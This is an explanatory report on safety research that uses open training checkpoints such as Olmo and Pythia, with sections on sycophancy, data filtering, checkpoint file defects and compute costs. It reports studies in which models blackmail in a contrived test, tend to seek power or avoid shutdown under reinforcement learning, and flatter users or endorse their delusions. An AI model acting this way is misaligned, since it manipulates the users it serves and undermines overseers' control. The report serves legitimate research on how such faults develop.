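A project in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, had much less success with filtering. The team fine-tuned the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B on a 1 per cent sample of its SFT data, about 25,000 examples. They chose habits that became more common, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that attribution methods ranked as most responsible, and trained again. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusal. When they removed the bold formatting from the training answers, the model still used bold as often as before.

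When the team mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the best method removed nearly all the bad advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 19 per cent to zero. But in the main experiment, a model fine-tuned only on coding problems picked up many of the same conversational habits. The team suspects that SFT mostly brings out a chatbot persona that the model already has, because Ai2's mid-training data contains many instructions and examples of worked reasoning.

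After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Olmo 3 did neither after its SFT. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini's base model on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, varying which model wrote the answers. Both faults persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

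The team then looked at 540 prompts that led to role-play. The model still blackmailed when trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but it mostly stopped when the sources were swapped. Yet removing the 540 prompts from the Gemini-answered data had almost no effect. The researchers could make this comparison because Ai2 had published a complete alternative set of prompts and answers, although outsiders cannot repeat it without Gemini's base model. They also warn that Olmo may have avoided blackmail because it was not capable enough to see the opportunity.

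These failures are compatible with the successes of Xiao and Aranguri and of *Chunky Post-Training*, where a limited set of examples had taught a narrow fault. The MATS team mostly chose broad habits, and removing examples from one stage will not remove a habit that the model learned earlier or that thousands of other examples also encourage. This explanation is incomplete, because the team's tests suggest that SFT did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering failed there too.

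### Studies that go back to pretraining

Sycophancy studies give some support to the idea that assistants retain behaviours from earlier training stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each main stage, using three published sycophancy tests. After SFT, the models scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after preference training, which researchers have often blamed for sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Later stages still mattered in some cases, such as Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning, during which its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

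Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, went back much further, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including 504 from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and wrote its first verdict for it, so that every model began from the same position. In one story, somebody puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The planted verdict is "wrong", and the user replies that the act was acceptable. The main score is

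S = P(model changes verdict after disagreement) − P(model changes verdict after a neutral remark)

averaged over runs that start from each verdict. The subtraction is important because immature models are inconsistent anyway. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46 per cent of the time after a neutral remark.

For that model, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Post-training then changed S by at most about 0.15. In other families the rise came at different points, and in Apertus, a Swiss model, it came only with supervised fine-tuning.

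Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives way on under pressure. They predicted this pattern for the final Tülu 3 8B, starting from how another model behaved without pressure. Adding that model's responses to pressure removed 85 per cent of the remaining error when they used Tülu's own checkpoint from after preference training, but only 19 per cent when they used a different assistant built on the same base. An auditor who wants to know where a particular assistant is weak therefore cannot rely on tests of a related one.

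*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding one of these directions while the model runs makes its answers show more of that trait. In Olmo 3, usable directions formed within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 3,000 of 1.4 million steps, and these early directions could still steer the finished assistant. Because of the gap in Olmo 3's early checkpoints, nobody can use the original run to see exactly how the directions formed.

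At least seven studies have used checkpoints from within pretraining to examine a safety problem, if bias and memorisation count as safety problems. They are the pronoun experiment, EleutherAI's forecasts of what models memorise, the bias measurements by van der Wal and colleagues, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the persona study, the work by Huang and Cai, and a study of how OLMo 2 learns to follow suggested answers. The last four date from 2026. Such work is unusual even among studies of how faults develop. Huang and Cai compare their work with seven other studies that follow sycophancy or similar tendencies through training, and only two of those seven used checkpoints from within pretraining.

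Only the pronoun experiment changed the pretraining data and resumed from a checkpoint. Researchers who want to filter pretraining data usually train new models, because a checkpoint has already been trained on the text they want to remove. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch without material related to biological weapons, and the models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. Checkpoint suites work better for studies that add or replace text late in training. But *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety data between pretraining and SFT, used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 instead of an open suite.

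Researchers can also search Olmo's pretraining text for the source of a behaviour. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents and estimated how much each type influenced Olmo 3's social reasoning. Fiction and other writing about people had the most influence. Making the model unlearn the most influential literary documents reduced its social reasoning more than making it unlearn random ones. They were studying an ability, but a safety team could use the same approach to look for the origins of deception or hostility.

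### Why post-training gets most of the attention

Ten of these fourteen safety studies from 2026, which are not a random sample, focused mainly on post-training. That focus makes sense because models learn to behave as assistants largely during the post-training stages, and Olmo offers each stage as a separate download, which makes them easy to compare. Repeating DPO on a few hundred thousand pairs also takes far less computing power than repeating a large part of pretraining. Preference data is unusually easy to interpret as well, because each pair records which of two answers the developers wanted.

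Few of these studies test checkpoints from within a training stage. An exception is *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tested whether reinforcement learning makes Olmo 3 more inclined to seek power or avoid shutdown as a means to its goals. The tendency rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level, so a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise. The study tested the 32B model only at the start and end of this stage, and the rate of answers showing the tendency fell from 36 to 22 per cent. These rates correspond to 27 and 17 out of 76 answers, and their margins of error overlap.

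### Whether the studies build on one another

Others have already built on Xiao and Aranguri's work. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applied their ranking method to a different fault, in which Olmo 3 learned during DPO to endorse a user's psychotic beliefs. Bhalla and colleagues used a probe from the same work to look for sycophantic examples in Dolci, although Aranguri is an author of both papers. The MATS team found some of its target habits with SURF, which Murray and colleagues had released as open code. It also tested several methods, including a variant of Goodfire's. The team's negative result was useful because it showed where that kind of method stops working.

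Other studies have also supported the finding that preference training can weaken refusals. Xiao and Aranguri found this effect in OLMo 2 at two sizes. Bhalla and colleagues, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found similar effects in Olmo 3, each using different tests. Bhalla and colleagues also produced the effect in Llama models, so it is not unique to Olmo's pretraining. However, all these models were trained on preference data that Ai2 assembled, and another developer's data might not have the same effect.

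Sycophancy researchers have been less coordinated. Yang and colleagues describe their study as the first to trace sycophancy systematically across every checkpoint of fully open models, but Huang and Cai had listed several closely related studies a month earlier. According to Huang and Cai, one of those studies found that base models rarely abandon their own correct answers when a user merely questions them. Yang and colleagues report that Olmo 3's base model gave up correct answers in 78 per cent of cases. Their test used more forceful objections, which may explain the difference, but confirming this would require running both tests on the same checkpoints.

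Some studies that appear to build on earlier work may only cite it, as *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) may do with *Deep Ignorance* and work by Xiao and Aranguri. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) did reuse Ai2's post-training pipeline to build deliberately flawed models.

Safety research on Olmo's post-training has begun to grow quickly since Xiao and Aranguri's paper appeared in February 2026. Much of the reuse involves a few connected groups at Goodfire, Google DeepMind and MATS, which share methods and Ai2's data more than new models. In these cases, no group continued training a model that another had altered, whereas worm researchers searched for new mutations in each other's strains.

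### The projects that nobody started

All these researchers had a question that suited the available files and enough computing power to answer it. Their papers cannot show how many others considered using Pythia or Olmo and gave up, or never thought of using them. The papers also cannot show why few experiments alter pretraining. Researchers may find such experiments too expensive, expect small models to be uninformative, or prefer other questions.

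These studies also don't show how often an open record would have helped if more people had tried one. Matlin told Ai2 that this kind of work would be impossible if researchers depended entirely on private laboratories. That is plausible for a study of pretraining documents, but the case of someone who needed Olmo is weak evidence about researchers who chose Llama or Qwen. Researchers who needed a model capable of planning blackmail may have been right to avoid Olmo, while those who needed only a model that flatters its users may have missed an opportunity. Distinguishing these cases would require asking the researchers who chose other models which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

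## Inspecting the files and tools, and costing an experiment

Some researchers have described what they found in a checkpoint suite's files, usually in an appendix or a model card. These notes and the documentation for the main software tools show roughly how much work it takes to get a result from a suite after downloading it.

### Gaps between checkpoints

For *Learning to Read Out*, a suite had to keep the same vocabulary throughout, give access to its output weights and include several checkpoints around step 1,000. Pythia and OLMo 2 7B qualified. Besides Olmo 3, Amber and SmolLM3, the team turned down six other suites:

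| Suite | Why the team did not use it |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | Fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 |
| OpenLLaMA | First checkpoints come after step 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | First intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, or 10 billion tokens |
| Tri | Wide intervals, and multilingual text that would need new controls |
| Cerebras-GPT | No documented early schedule, and some models need custom loading code |
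| Crystal | Different version names for each phase, custom loading code, and training text that mixes code with prose |

Six of the nine rejections were mainly about checkpoint spacing. Spacing is harder for a user to fix than the other problems, which a programmer can solve by writing a loader or working out which step a label refers to.

However, the list doesn't rank the suites by quality. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* used three of the rejected suites without trouble for its coarser question.

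Even Pythia's checkpoints can be too far apart. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a task in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M preferred the right name in only 32 per cent of cases, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It later became almost perfect. Its overall text prediction improved throughout, so the average loss did not reveal the dip. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads had begun to copy the repeated name before another had learned to suppress it.

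In the three official Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin examined, accuracy was lowest at step 1,000 or 2,000, so only a few checkpoints cover the dip. They therefore trained their extra copy of the 160M model and saved it every 50 steps through this period. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. Because the copy had its own random seed, it can't show exactly where the low point fell in EleutherAI's run.

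The wide spacing did not prevent the discovery. Dahiya and Blondin ran most of their experiments on the official checkpoints, and they found the same dip in nine more 160M runs by van der Wal and colleagues. Safety researchers may also care less about a fault that disappears this early, unless it reveals how lasting faults develop.

### Duplicate and mislabelled files

A checkpoint can also contain the wrong weights. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) planned to use 40 BLOOM checkpoints in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, but found that ten of them formed five identical pairs. For example, the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 of the 560M model match byte for byte. Since they couldn't tell which label was right, they dropped both files in every pair.

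This left the 1.7B model with no usable checkpoint before step 50,000. In the 1.1B model, whose eight checkpoints all differ, the internal representations of different languages abruptly began to overlap between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The 1.7B model may have changed at a similar point, but researchers can't tell from its remaining files what it was like beforehand.

A duplicate loads without an error. Someone who tested the 560M model without comparing the files would get the same score at steps 10,000 and 500,000, and could easily conclude that the model had learned the task early.

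Pythia has had a similar problem. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned inspection of the suite's files, reports that until late February 2026 the repositories named for the standard 14M and 31M models held models that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile. The nine reruns of each size used the standard Pile, so when van der Wal and colleagues compared the original runs with the reruns, the training data differed as well as the seed. EleutherAI's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, listed the two models as standard and promised deduplicated versions later. Anyone who loaded them by name before the correction, as *Start Making Sense(s)* probably did with the 14M model, got the deduplicated version.

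The *Pythia Paths* inspection also found that the configuration files for the 6.9B and 12B models lacked a setting for the random starting weights, so EleutherAI initialised these models differently from the smaller ones. This and the different learning rates make it harder to attribute a difference between a small and a large Pythia model to size alone. Step labels in the archived first version of the suite can also mislead. For three sizes, the checkpoint labelled "step1000" is from step 500, because EleutherAI used batches twice as large and renamed the checkpoints to match the others by number of training tokens.

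Most of these faults take little work to catch. Comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints calculated from files, reveals duplicates without running a model. Researchers can also record the version identifier of each file they load, so that readers can tell which version was used if the developer later replaces the file. A resource centre like ATCC could do these checks once for everyone.

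The files don't show how many people a fault deterred. These reports all come from completed studies, and someone who gave up on BLOOM and switched to Qwen would have had little reason to report it. The published reasons may also be incomplete, since a team that already knew Pythia well could have chosen it first and listed the drawbacks of the alternatives afterwards. Even a serious fault doesn't deter people who are unaware of it. Researchers kept using the mislabelled 14M model because they didn't know about the error, so it may have affected their results but can't explain low use.

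### Loading checkpoints into other tools

Researchers who want to examine a model's internals usually need a library that lets them record and change the model's activity as it runs. Adding a new type of model to TransformerLens, a popular library, used to take considerable work because its developers had to rewrite the model in their own code and check that the copy behaved the same, according to a project description on Manifund, a funding site.

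Version 3.0 of TransformerLens instead wraps the model code that Hugging Face already distributes. A developer writes one adapter for each architecture, or model design, and the library had 48 at release, including one for OLMo. The Olmo 3 adapter, described in TransformerLens' *olmo3 module*, mostly reuses the OLMo 2 adapter because the components are the same.

The loading function documented in TransformerLens' *bridge module* also accepts a version name, a checkpoint number or a training step. Loading an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia or Olmo should therefore take little more code than loading the finished model. A lack of library support is probably no longer a good reason to use only final weights, at least for these suites.

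Olmicro may need more work because, in Ai2's design, only 20 per cent of the layers use full attention. The other 80 per cent are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text forward. A method that looks for attention heads, like Dahiya and Blondin's, would apply directly to only one layer in five. TransformerLens already supports Mamba, which has no ordinary attention, so recurrent layers are no barrier in principle. But researchers would still need to adapt many of the methods they developed on Pythia, which could slow the move to the newer suite.

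### Interpretability tools trained for one checkpoint

Some tools must themselves be trained. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a small network that learns to split a model's activity into features. It is trained on one model's activity and may fit another checkpoint poorly because the directions that represent features drift as the model trains.

Published tools mostly cover finished base models. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring model internals, has offered sparse autoencoders for Olmo 3's 7B base model since May. It also has a Jacobian lens, another fitted tool for reading internal activity, for that model but not for the post-training stages. The repository *olmo-3-7b-jlens* is meant to fill this gap, but it contained only a plan when last checked.

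Training a separate autoencoder on every checkpoint also makes it hard to follow one feature over time. The same feature can have a different number in each autoencoder, and autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features. A researcher would have to match the feature across dozens of autoencoders and could easily make mistakes.

*Learning to Read Out* avoided this by fitting one dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once, so that each feature kept the same number throughout. The released dictionaries cover three Pythia sizes and OLMo 2 7B, but they break down only the weights of the output layer, which turns internal activity into word predictions. They are useful for studying how that step develops during training, but can't show, for example, whether a feature for deception formed in an earlier layer.

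### What LensLapse adds

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free web application, released in November, that lets people explore checkpoints without writing code. The application uses the logit lens, which passes the activity after each layer straight to the output layer to give a rough indication of which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Users type a prompt and move a slider through training to see the predictions change.

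Okada and colleagues compared eight other interactive tools, only two of which let users move through training. One works with models that users train themselves, and the other is a gallery of fixed outputs that doesn't show the layers.

LensLapse includes the 14M, 70M and 160M Pythia models. For ready-made prompts, it shows 38 checkpoints of the two smaller models and 20 of the largest. Users can also run their own prompts locally in the browser, on up to 20 checkpoints per model. Each 70M checkpoint is 142 megabytes, so a first run through all 20 downloads about 2.8 gigabytes.

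One example shows why several checkpoints are better than two. Given a sentence about the capital of Japan, Pythia 70M first ranked "Tokyo" top at step 8,000. It then ranked other answers higher for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and ranked "Tokyo" top at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints overall. Comparing only step 8,000 with the end of training would miss this gap.

LensLapse is well suited to teaching and to trying out an idea before writing code, but for now it is less useful for safety research. The hosted version has no Olmo model, and it predicts only the next word after a live prompt, whereas a test for flattery or deception normally needs a whole answer. People can load other models on their own machines, but Okada and colleagues measured browser speed only for models up to 160M parameters.

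The lens's readings from the middle layers can also be unreliable, and early in training the output layer is still changing rapidly. In an example from *Learning to Read Out*, Pythia 1B at step 1,000 wrongly ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the same internal activity favoured "are" when the team passed it through the output layer from the end of training. A date read from LensLapse early in training may therefore be too late.

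### Rebuilding the training data and resuming a run

Finding the text Pythia was trained on between two checkpoints takes more preparation. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, users need to download the prepared data in pieces and merge them, which takes over a day of computer time but little memory. A viewer script can then show the text from any range of steps. At two bytes per token, the 300 billion tokens of a full run fill about 600 gigabytes. Pietro Lesci, who helped make the extra Pythia runs, has republished the deduplicated data, already in order, in a common table format and as readable text. Most users can probably use this version and skip the merging step.

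Resuming training takes still more work. Users have to install an old version of EleutherAI's training program, adjust the batch size for their number of GPUs (the processors that train and run models) so that it matches the original, and convert the results to another format before testing them. EleutherAI warns in the documentation that people sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for reasons it could not work out.

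The optimizer state is another difficulty. EleutherAI said it offered optimizer files for general download only for the final step, and asked anyone who needed earlier ones to email two staff members. *Pythia Paths* found that many more have since appeared, although their names and coverage are inconsistent. It recommends testing them before use by repeating one training step from the saved state and checking that the loss and the new weights match the original.

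Such a test matters for causal studies like the pronoun experiment, which used the original run as its control. If a resumed run doesn't reproduce the original, researchers have to train a second model on the unaltered text, which doubles the computing cost.

### Storage

Most released weights take two bytes per parameter, so a 12-billion-parameter checkpoint needs about 24 gigabytes. In LensLapse, the 70M model takes 142 megabytes, close to the 140 expected from this rule.

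| Pythia files | One checkpoint each | 20 each | All 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B model | 24 GB | 480 GB | 3.7 TB |
| All eight sizes | 49 GB | 1 TB | 7.6 TB |

The versions trained on deduplicated text would take up the same amount of space again. But a researcher who only wants to test each checkpoint can download one, test it and delete it before downloading the next. For the 12B model, this never requires much more than 24 gigabytes of disk space, and downloading all 154 checkpoints at one gigabit per second would take just over eight hours.

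Storing each weight in one byte would halve these figures but could distort the results. When Okada and colleagues tried this with Pythia 70M, the final checkpoint's top prediction matched the original in only 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the compression method. Compression changed predictions less at earlier checkpoints, so it could create a false trend over training.

Optimizer states are much larger than weights. If they store two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight for each parameter, at four bytes each, a 12B checkpoint needs another 144 gigabytes, or about 22 terabytes for all 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI gave size as one reason for not hosting these files for every step.

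### Computing time

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. For a model with N parameters and T tokens, on a GPU that performs R operations per second, the time in seconds is therefore

testing: 2NT / R  training: 6NT / R

The estimates below are for Pythia 6.9B. They assume an older data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's A100, that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The evaluation has 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. Each sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features, covers one layer and is trained on 500 million tokens.

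| Experiment on Pythia 6.9B | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate 1 checkpoint | 0.08 | $0.15 |
| Evaluate 20 | 1.5 | $3 |
| Evaluate all 154 | 12 | $24 |
| Train an autoencoder on 1 checkpoint | 21 | $43 |
| Train one on each of 20 | 430 | $860 |
| Train one on each of 154 | 3,300 | $6,600 |
| Resume training for 1,000 steps | 240 | $480 |
| Resume for the last 7 per cent of the run | 2,400 | $4,800 |
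| Repeat the whole run | 34,500 | $69,000 |

Almost anyone with access to a GPU can afford to run a simple test on every checkpoint. The test costs more if the model has to write long answers, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently, and more still if another model has to grade them. At the price per item that Xiao and Aranguri gave for a language model judge, grading 10,000 answers would cost $13 per checkpoint, or about $2,000 for all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model, which is far more than running the model would cost.

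Interpretability tools can take less compute than the table suggests. *Learning to Read Out* fitted its dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B in 16 to 32 GPU-hours in total, because it analysed the weights directly instead of running text through the model. Running text takes more compute, but most questions about internal activity would still require it.

Experiments that test a cause can cost much more. A single resumed run like the 6.9B pronoun experiment would cost about $4,800, and three such runs plus three new control runs would cost about $29,000. This may be one reason so few researchers have changed pretraining data, although by the same formula a 1,000-step test on a small model costs only a few dollars of computing.

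These figures are rough, especially for small models, which use a large GPU inefficiently. The 31M training runs in *Learning to Read Out* took about 21 hours each on a cheaper GPU, four times the formula's estimate. The formula gives 56 GPU-hours for Dahiya and Blondin's 10,000-step run, but the run could well have taken several times that.

Newer hardware has made training faster. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model (275M parameters) takes Ai2 about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Training the 2.7B model takes about a week on 16 such machines, or 21,500 GPU-hours. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $1,000 and $108,000.

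Both times imply about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, ten times the rate in the table. If Pythia ran as efficiently on one of these machines, repeating the last 7 per cent of the 6.9B run would take about 30 hours. Repeating the last 7 per cent of pretraining for the smallest Olmicro model would take less than two hours, and nine more full pretraining runs of that model with new seeds would cost about $8,600. An outside group could therefore run the repeats that the smallest Olmicro model lacks, though nine repeats of the 2.7B model would cost almost $1 million.

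### What sampling saves

Using 20 checkpoints instead of 154 cuts the cost of downloading, testing and training separate tools by 87 per cent. Spacing them more closely early in training is usually better, because 20 checkpoints spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 steps would be about 7,000 steps apart and would miss the early dip that Dahiya and Blondin studied.

A researcher can also start with 20 checkpoints and add more where something changes. If a behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at another 7,000 steps later, repeatedly testing the middle of the interval that contains the change narrows it to 1,000 steps with about three more tests. This works only if the behaviour appears once and stays. With a case like "Tokyo", which came and went, the search could find one change and miss the others.

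Sampling doesn't reduce the compute needed to resume training, which depends on how much text the model processes. Researchers still have to prepare the data, check the labels and write a test that works on both partly trained and fully trained models. Sampling also can't make up for missing checkpoints or seeds.

### Whether AI coding agents reduce the work

For simple studies, a researcher's time costs more than the computing. At an assumed $60 an hour, two days spent getting files and software to work cost $960, 40 times the computing cost of evaluating all 154 checkpoints of the 6.9B model.

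AI coding agents can probably take over much of this work now. Installing old software, converting file formats and running a test on each checkpoint are ordinary programming tasks, and the results are often easy to check. For example, an agent can check the merged deduplicated data against the checksum in EleutherAI's documentation, and check a new loader by comparing its outputs with those of the original model. It is hard to estimate how much time agents save without timing people on the same checkpoint study with and without one.

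Agents help less with mistakes that produce no error message. An agent asked to evaluate BLOOM at steps 10,000 and 500,000 could run working code on two copies of the same file unless it first compared the files. Researchers also still have to decide whether a test, for example of sycophancy, is meaningful for a model that has not yet learned to answer questions. And agents don't make GPUs cheaper, so retraining remains expensive even when the code is easy to write.

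If awkward files and software have been the main obstacle, agents should soon lead to many more studies that evaluate intermediate checkpoints, because the remaining cost is small. If such studies remain rare in safety research, it is more likely because researchers doubt small models can answer their questions, or prefer to study something else.

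## Experiments on whether findings carry over to other models

Researchers may doubt that small open models are useful for answering safety questions for any of five reasons. A finding could be an accident of one training run, hold only at small sizes, depend on one developer's recipe, or disappear when post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Even a finding without these four problems might reveal little about the most capable commercial models. For a species used as a research model, Ankeny and Leonelli would call this a question of representational scope. Researchers have run experiments on all five problems, but mostly on language skills and memorisation rather than deception or other dangerous behaviour.

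### Other random seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues compared their 45 Pythia reruns with EleutherAI's five originals, for a total of ten runs at each model size. With few exceptions, the runs developed the same way. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000. By about step 10,000, probes could read nearly as much grammar and meaning from most models' internal activity as they ever would.

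The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, κ between the original run and a rerun settled near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, the two runs give the same answer to only 62.5 per cent of the questions. At 14M and 31M, some of the disagreement may come from the data, because those original runs used the deduplicated Pile.

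Two runs with the same average score can fail on different questions. A safety researcher can reasonably expect an average failure rate to hold for another seed, but can't expect the same of a claim that the model mishandles a particular prompt. Gender-bias scores also varied widely between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mostly to unreliable tests.

Only two of the 50 runs had unusual final accuracy. Both were at 410M, the largest size in the set, and both had a sudden spike in training loss. With two bad runs out of ten, the true rate of bad runs at that size could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Nobody can estimate the rate for the larger Pythia models, which have one run each. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, they have not published the intermediate checkpoints.

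Smaller models did help identify the two bad runs. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics about the weights, such as their average size, to sort every checkpoint into one of five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs left one state too early and later fell back. When they defined the states from the 31M, 70M or 160M runs, the time each 410M run spent in each state accounted for 96 to 97 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. When they used the 14M runs instead, it accounted for only 18 per cent.

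This is direct evidence that a pattern from small models can reveal problems in a larger one, but it is weaker than it looks. The two bad runs supply much of the variation, and a regression on ten runs can fit closely without predicting well. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so a developer who used it to stop a failing run would save at most 16 per cent of the compute.

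### Larger models in the same suite

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested whether Pythia models of different sizes do a task the same way. They looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can do a task almost unaided. To check a circuit, they disrupted the rest of the network and measured how well the model still did the task. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

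They used four tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and the test with Mary and John that Dahiya and Blondin also used. In the last test, the 160M model works in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John". A third group then copies "Mary" or lowers the probability of "John".

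The heads that do this appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes. In the 160M model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The three-step method stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, and the figures generally stayed above 50 per cent throughout training in models from 160M to 2.8B. A record of what each head does may therefore be out of date a few checkpoints later, even if the description of the method is still right.

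The study was more likely to find similarities because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn. Even so, the 70M model never learned the names task. All Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order, which could help explain why the heads appear at similar times. Larger models used larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues think results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which can have more than one solution.

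Memorisation is closer to a safety problem, because a model that repeats its training text can leak personal information. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which passages a large Pythia model would memorise by using smaller models or early checkpoints of the same model. Such a forecast can fail in two ways, which researchers measure separately:

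precision = correct warnings / all warnings

recall = correct warnings / all passages that the large model memorises

Suppose the large model will memorise 100 passages, and a small model has memorised 30, including 27 of those 100. If we predict that the large model will memorise the same 30 passages, 27 of the 30 predictions are right, so precision is 90 per cent. But the predictions miss 73 of the 100 passages, so recall is only 27 per cent.

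The forecasts for Pythia 12B had high precision but low recall, which *Pythia Paths* concludes was too low for a privacy guarantee. Recall matters more than precision here. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, whereas a missed passage means training the full model and then finding that it leaks.

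Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues also compared forecasts that use equal amounts of compute. A full run of the 2.8B model takes about as much compute as the first 23 per cent of the 12B run, so a developer has to choose between a finished small model and an unfinished large one. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests that early checkpoints contain more information than the usual test reveals. That test counts a passage as memorised only if the model reproduces a whole stretch of it exactly. The study looked at single tokens instead and found that much of the memorisation had happened before step 20,000, or 14 per cent of the way through training. This made it possible to predict memorisation much earlier.

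Some effects are largely absent from small models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested whether Pythia models do better on questions whose key terms are common in the training text. After step 65,000, about 45 per cent of the way through training, this relationship appeared in models with 2.8B parameters or more, but mostly not in smaller ones. A researcher who used only the 410M model would have concluded that frequency hardly matters, which is wrong for the larger models. Researchers also cannot use Pythia's extra random seeds to check how reliable the effect is, because those cover only models up to 410M.

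Small models can also have problems that larger ones don't. Van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, most clearly in the smallest models. Earlier researchers attributed such declines to small models having too little capacity to represent a large vocabulary. If a 70M model became worse at recognising harmful requests late in training, this capacity limit would be a likely explanation to rule out first.

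Average scores are easier to predict. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the results of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the 2.7B model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. But the 2.7B model is about twice the size of the next largest and was trained on about twice as much text, so the forecast covered only a roughly fourfold increase in compute. Scores rose from 27.4 at 275M to 56.5 at 2.7B, about 29 points for a tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model with about 80 billion parameters would score 100, so the gains must eventually slow.

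### Other training recipes

Pythia models share a design and a dataset, so a finding that holds across them could still depend on EleutherAI's choices. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compared ten models from the Pythia, Olmo and LLM360 families on 91 short tasks, which ranged from copying a word to translating one and then spelling the result backwards. For each model, it recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed 80 per cent, and ranked the tasks in the order the model learned them.

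The study compared these rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 45 pairs of models, the average was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder combinations. Some of the pairs show how much size matters:

| Models compared | Main difference | Correlation |
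|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | Size, less than twofold | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | Recipe | 0.92 |
| Amber 7B and Pythia 12B | Recipe | 0.90 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | Size, 13-fold | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M | Both | 0.64 |

OLMo 2 1B learned skills in an order closer to Pythia 1.4B's than to OLMo 2 13B's. For these simple skills, a large difference in size seems to affect the order more than a different developer and dataset do.

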